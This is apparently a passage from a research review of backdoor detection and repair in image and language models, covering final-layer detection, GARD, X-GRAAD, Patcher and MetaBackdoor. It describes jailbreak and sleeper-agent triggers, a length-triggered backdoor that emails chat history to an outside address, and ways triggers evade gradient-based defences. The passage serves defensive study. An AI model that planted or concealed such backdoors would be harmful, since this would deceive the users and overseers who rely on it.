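A defender may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing what the trigger looks like. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) look for unusual weights and biases in the final layer, without computing input gradients. They report detecting 97.17% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagging 0.95% of clean ones, in about a millisecond per network. They say Neural Cleanse takes more than eight days on a network with 250 classes. The final layer can reveal the target class but not where the trigger is, because its weights do not correspond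 to positions in the image.

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows why the position a gradient method finds may not be the trigger's. It studies backdoors in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions by representing both in the same space. In one network, backdoored with the BadCLIP attack, the trigger was a 16 × 16 patch in the bottom right corner. In another, backdoored with BadVision, it was a faint pattern over the whole image. The target class was "mushroom" in both.

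For each of 256 clean photographs, Wang, Cai and colleagues used gradient steps to find a change that moved the image's representation as far as possible. They tried both a faint change to the whole image and a 32 × 32 patch in the centre. The search used no information about the target class or the trigger. The table shows how much each change raised the average probability of "mushroom" compared with a random starting pattern, and where "mushroom" ranked among the 1,000 classes by average rise in probability from the clean images.

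| Planted trigger | Gradient-made change | Rise in target probability | Rank of target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in corner | Patch in centre | 3.43 points | 1 |
| Patch in corner | Whole image | 0.11 points | 147 |
| Whole image | Whole image | 30.61 points | 1 |
| Whole image | Patch in centre | 0.03 points | 218 |

The central patch exposed the target class even though it differed from the trigger in size and position. This may be because CLIP's first layer applies the same weights to every part of the image, so a patch in one place can produce some of the features that the network learned from a patch in another.

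The rise of 3.43 points is small compared with the planted trigger's 99.94% success rate. The ranking is also hard to interpret without knowing the kind of trigger, because some class always comes first. In a related test, Wang, Cai and colleagues examined InverTune, a defence that uses a local patch to identify the target class. It correctly identified "banana" when the trigger was a patch, but when they replaced the trigger with a pattern over the whole image, it identified "screen", with 73% of the images in that class.

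In contrast to these results, the untargeted steps of Abad, Franch and colleagues seldom led to the target class, perhaps because the two searches had different objectives. Making the correct class less likely takes an image across the nearest class boundary, whereas moving its representation as far as possible can take it well past that boundary. The networks and the sizes of the changes also differed.

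GARD, the defence that Wang, Cai and colleagues build on this search, retrains the network to give the altered images nearly the same representations as the clean originals. With 20,000 clean images, it reduced the planted triggers' success rates to below 1% for all six attacks on two versions of CLIP. With 1,000 images, the BadVision trigger still succeeded 87.59% of the time. These tests used only the planted triggers, and Abad, Franch and colleagues consider such tests insufficient to show that a backdoor is gone.

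A method can therefore expose a backdoor without locating its trigger. The central patch correctly pointed to "mushroom", but a defender who used the patch's position to look for the trigger would have checked the middle of each suspicious photograph and missed the trigger in the corner.

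## Do gradients pick out trigger words in language models?

In text, a typical trigger is a rare string such as "cf" that the attacker inserts into an ordinary sentence. The defender wants to know which words in a suspicious text caused the output. Because the text already contains the trigger, the trigger neurons should be active, and the defender avoids the difficulty of working from clean inputs.

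### From pixels to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A token such as "cf" can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so the gradient is taken with respect to the embedding, whose numbers can. If *s* is the output score and eₖ is the embedding of the *k*th token, the gradient gₖ = ∂s/∂eₖ has one entry for each number in the embedding.

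To compare tokens, the defender has to reduce each gradient to a single number. One option is its norm, ‖gₖ‖, which measures how fast the score changes when the embedding moves in the direction that changes it fastest. Another is its product with the embedding, gₖ · eₖ, which estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding were zero. Integrated gradients refine this product.

Take a backdoored classifier that should recognise "a fine cf film" as a positive review. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, *p* for praise and *r* for resemblance to the trigger, and the score for "negative" is

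s = Σₖ [−pₖ + 10 max(0, rₖ − 1)]

The classifier predicts "negative" if *s* is above zero.

| Token | Embedding (p, r) | Gradient | Norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 0.2 | −1, 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| fine | 2.0, 0.3 | −1, 0 | 1 | −2.0 |
| cf | 0.1, 1.4 | −1, 10 | 10.05 | 13.9 |
| film | 0.2, 0.1 | −1, 0 | 1 | −0.2 |

The score is 1.6 with "cf" and −2.3 without it, so the trigger changes the prediction. Both measures pick out "cf". The norm is the same for "a" and "fine", while the product shows that "fine" counts strongly against "negative". The product also overstates the trigger's effect. It gives 13.9, but setting the trigger's embedding to zero would lower the score by only 3.9, because the trigger neuron switches off long before the embedding reaches zero.

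The norm works here because the trigger neuron is applied to each token separately. If the classifier added up the embeddings first and applied the neuron to the sum, every token would have the same gradient, and the norms could not distinguish the trigger from other tokens. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, fall between these two cases because they process each position separately but also mix information between positions.

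### Combining gradients with attention

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use the gradient norm in a defence called X-GRAAD. They combine it with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer mixes information between tokens. Each token distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens in the text. X-GRAAD averages these weights over every layer and attention head, then adds up the weight that each token receives. If Aₖ is that total, the token's score is

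(Aₖ − 1) × ‖gₖ‖ / (average norm in the text)

The 1 is the average attention per token, since the attention from *n* tokens sums to *n*. The gradient is of the predicted class's score before softmax, so a confident prediction does not shrink it. The text's anomaly score is its highest token score.

In the film review, the average norm is 3.26, so the second factor is 3.08 for "cf" and 0.31 for each other word. If "cf" receives 1.9 units of attention, it scores 0.9 × 3.08 = 2.8. If "fine" receives 0.9, it scores about −0.03. A token that receives below-average attention has a negative score, however large its gradient, so X-GRAAD can find a trigger only if the trigger has both a large gradient and above-average attention.

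The defender sets a threshold at the 95th percentile of the anomaly scores of clean texts. When a text's score exceeds it, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious token or tokens, and the same model classifies the altered text. Changing "cf" to "cxf", for example, should produce different tokens that no longer activate the trigger neuron. About 5% of clean texts also exceed the threshold, but a small spelling mistake seldom changes how the model classifies them.

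Das and colleagues tested three main attacks. In a text version of BadNets, the attacker adds rare words to the training texts. RIPPLES modifies the training objective to strengthen the backdoor, and LWS learns which words to substitute. The classifiers were transformers of the BERT family, which read a whole text at once. They classified single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and full film reviews (IMDb) by sentiment, and news items (AG's News) by topic. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates of the three attacks after the defence, in per cent.

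| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 0–2.7 | 0.2–9.0 | 0–0.3 |
| ALBERT | 0.2–20.1 | 0.1–6.0 | 0–0.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0–1.8 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.7–26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 10.8–22.4 | 8.6–26.2 | 2.1–48.5 |

On BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, X-GRAAD usually left a much lower attack success rate than the five defences it was compared with. For BERT on IMDb under the BadNets attack, fine-tuning on clean data left a success rate of 82.1%, and PURE, which removes suspicious attention heads, left 39.2%. ONION, which deletes words that a language model finds improbable, left 14.3%. X-GRAAD was less effective on DeBERTa, where it left 48.5% on AG's News with BadNets, compared with 3.9% for ONION.

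Clean accuracy was between 88% and 95% in 25 of the 27 tests on BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT. The two exceptions, 84.4% and 81.5%, were on ALBERT. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, and Das and colleagues found that its anomaly scores were lower and closer together. They therefore lowered its threshold to the 65th percentile, which means altering about a third of clean texts.

Das and colleagues do not report how often the highest-scoring token was the trigger, so these results describe the defence as a whole. A large drop in attack success is still indirect evidence that the token often was the trigger, because a spelling mistake elsewhere in the sentence would leave "cf" intact. The zero attack success rates for BERT are surprisingly low, though. Under the BadNets attack on SST-2, the defended model was 92.3% accurate on clean sentences, so it should have called a few positive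 reviews negative even without a trigger. The reported rates may leave out such errors.

The results also provide little evidence about gradients alone. In a separate comparison on AG's News, the combined score gave lower attack success than either the gradient or the attention score alone, for every model and attack tested.

When the trigger was a phrase, the score tended to pick out only part of it. Das and colleagues trained BERT models with the triggers "a crimson echo", "james bond" and "the silver quill". In the examples they plot, the highest scores went to "crimson", "bond" and the two pieces of "quill". Altering only the highest-scoring token reduced attack success to between 1.2% and 5.8%. A defender could therefore disable the backdoor without learning the full phrase, much as trigger inversion can recover a working part of an image patch.

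### Tracing one harmful answer to its trigger

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, and a backdoor in one may have no fixed output. In a jailbreak backdoor, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, so the output depends on the request. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who has the model's weights and a single user report, consisting of a prompt *x* and the model's unsafe response *r*.

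Their method uses the response itself to define the loss. If t₁, …, t_M are the tokens of the response, the loss is

L = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The loss L is low when the model assigns a high probability to the whole response. The method computes the gradient of L with respect to each prompt token's embedding and uses the gradient's norm as the token's saliency. It then splits the tokens into two groups with k-means and treats the group with the higher average saliency as the trigger.

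Clustering removes the need to set a threshold or know how many tokens the trigger has. If ordinary tokens have an average saliency of 0.4 and trigger tokens average 2.8, the boundary between the groups is the midpoint, 1.6. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the phrase "Current year: 2026" precedes a request for advice on hunting jaguars and has the highest saliency.

Patcher can find a trigger only if the reported prompt contains one. The defender may not know whether it does, because models sometimes answer harmful requests without a backdoor. If the prompt has no trigger, k-means still returns a group of higher-scoring words unless all the saliency scores are equal, but these are ordinary words from the request. Patcher therefore locates a suspected trigger but does not establish that the model has a backdoor.

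Gao and colleagues measured how well the marked tokens matched the trigger. Precision is the share of marked tokens that belong to the trigger, and recall is the share of the trigger's tokens that the method marked. The table compares results from the main SST-2 experiments with those from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Attack | Trigger | Main: precision, recall | Qwen2.5-32B: precision, recall |
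|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak backdoor | Phrase | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.96 |
| BadNets | Phrase | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.94 |
| Composite | Phrase, "aff" and "cff" | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.84, 0.93 |
| POLISHED | Phrase | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.86, 0.95 |
| Sleeper Agents | Phrase | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.94 |

The method flagged nearly all of the trigger, along with a few ordinary tokens. This corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.75 to 0.84 in the main experiments, compared with an average of 0.46 that Lin and colleagues found for plain gradients on image patches. The comparison is loose because they scored rectangles in images with about 50,000 pixels, while a prompt may have only a few dozen tokens.

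Four of the five attacks also use the same phrase, "Current year: 2026", and differ in how the attacker trains the model to respond to it. The composite attack, which adds two rare strings, had the lowest precision and recall in both sets of experiments. When Gao and colleagues planted two backdoors in one model, precision fell from 0.86 with two clusters to 0.65 with three and 0.32 with four.

It is somewhat surprising that the observed response works so well as the label, because it corresponds to the target class in an image classifier, and Chan and Ong found poisoned images more easily with the base class. A response token to which the model assigns a probability near 1 adds little to the gradient, so tokens with lower probability have the most influence. Many of those tokens may have more to do with the topic than with the trigger. However, Gao and colleagues found no loss of accuracy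 with longer responses. They suggest that the trigger affects every part of the response, so additional tokens provide more evidence. A defender could also compute the loss for a refusal, which would be closer to using the base label.

### Repairing the model

Once it has marked the trigger, Patcher retrains the model. It inserts the marked tokens at random positions in harmful prompts, keeping them in their original order, and trains the model to refuse the prompts both with and without the trigger. Two penalties discourage changes to the model's output probabilities on safe prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. The defender needs 150 safe and 150 harmful examples.

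On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced attack success from 91–99% to at most 5% across five attacks and four tasks, while task accuracy fell by no more than five percentage points. Attack success also stayed near zero for every trigger length Gao and colleagues tested.

The repair depended on the marked tokens. When Gao and colleagues left out the prompts with the inserted trigger and used only ordinary refusals, attack success remained between 88% and 96%. Chan and Ong did not report a similar comparison for their image pattern, so Patcher provides clearer evidence that locating a trigger helps remove it.

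The repair does not require an exact match, since it worked even though about one marked token in seven was an ordinary word. It may not always require gradients either. Gao and colleagues also had language models read the prompt and point out suspicious text. One version of this reduced attack success to 1% or 2% for the four attacks that used only the phrase, but left it at 57% for the composite attack. The composite attack is a better test of what gradients add, because a date in front of an unrelated request is easy to notice.

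A strong trigger can also hide a weaker one. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that responded to either one random trigger or a combination of others, and put both kinds in the reported prompt. They expected a single round to find only the more salient trigger, so they repaired the model and computed the gradients again to look for the other.

### When the trigger is not a word

Some triggers are features of how a text is written, such as a certain sentence structure or an old-fashioned style, rather than particular words. Das and colleagues did not test X-GRAAD on triggers of this kind, and their threat model assumes short, rare words. A style trigger would probably be hard to detect with their score. If it raised the gradient equally at every token, dividing by the average would cancel the increase, and no token would stand out.

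The closest case in the Patcher experiments is what Gao and colleagues call a semantic trigger, a scenario that the attacker can describe in different words. It succeeded 72% of the time before the repair, less often than the fixed phrase, and 1% of the time afterwards. These figures show that the repair worked, but not which words the gradient marked.

A trigger can also be independent of the wording. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to input length. Such a backdoor can activate when a text has, for example, at least 90 tokens, even if every word in it is ordinary. As few as 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%.

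Wen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a news item in two backdoored models. In the first, the trigger was "cf" at the start of the text, and most of the attribution fell on "cf". In the second, the trigger was the length of the text, and the item crossed the threshold immediately after the word "proportions". Attribution was higher around that point and on the words after it, but was not concentrated on any one token. This is a single example judged by eye, and they describe attribution as only correlational. They used it to suggest a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the model's inputs.

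A transformer needs to know the order of its tokens, so it receives a position number for each one. Wen and colleagues altered these numbers for texts of 30 to 60 tokens, which were too short to activate a 90-token trigger:

| Change to the position numbers | Texts given the target label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 to each | 24.2% |
| Add 80 to each | 24.2% |
| Double the spacing | 81.7% |
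| Triple the spacing | 100% |

The 24.2% roughly equals the share of news items that really belong to the target class. The backdoor therefore responded to the distances between tokens, not to their absolute positions. In another test, adding 50 dummy tokens that the attention mechanism ignored had no effect, which ruled out the physical length of the input as an explanation.

These experiments also show why a gradient with respect to embeddings is poorly suited to this trigger. The gradient measures the effect of changing a token's content while its position stays the same, but the backdoor depends on position. Any other words in the same positions after the threshold would also activate it. A gradient with respect to the position numbers might be more informative, because the position encodings in many of these models vary smoothly.

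The repairs in X-GRAAD and Patcher would probably fail here too, although Wen and colleagues did not test either defence. X-GRAAD changes a character in a marked word, which doesn't shorten the text and may even split the word into more tokens. Patcher would insert the marked words into other prompts, but those prompts might still be too short to activate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for their repair requires prompts that activate the backdoor.

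ONION is a word-based defence that deletes improbable words. In the most aggressive setting that Wen and colleagues tried, it shortened texts from an average of 100 tokens to 89.9, but the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. Its small effect came from making some texts too short.

A long conversation can activate a length trigger without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues trained a model to send the chat history to an outside email address once the conversation was long enough. It produced the email command in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones. They did not compute attributions for these conversations. Even if a gradient highlighted words in the latest message, that message would have mattered mainly because of the earlier text.

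Attackers can also combine the two kinds of trigger, as Wen and colleagues did with a backdoor that required both "cf" and a minimum input length. An attribution map might highlight "cf" in a long triggered text, but a defender who then tested "cf" in short sentences would see normal behaviour and could wrongly dismiss it as harmless.
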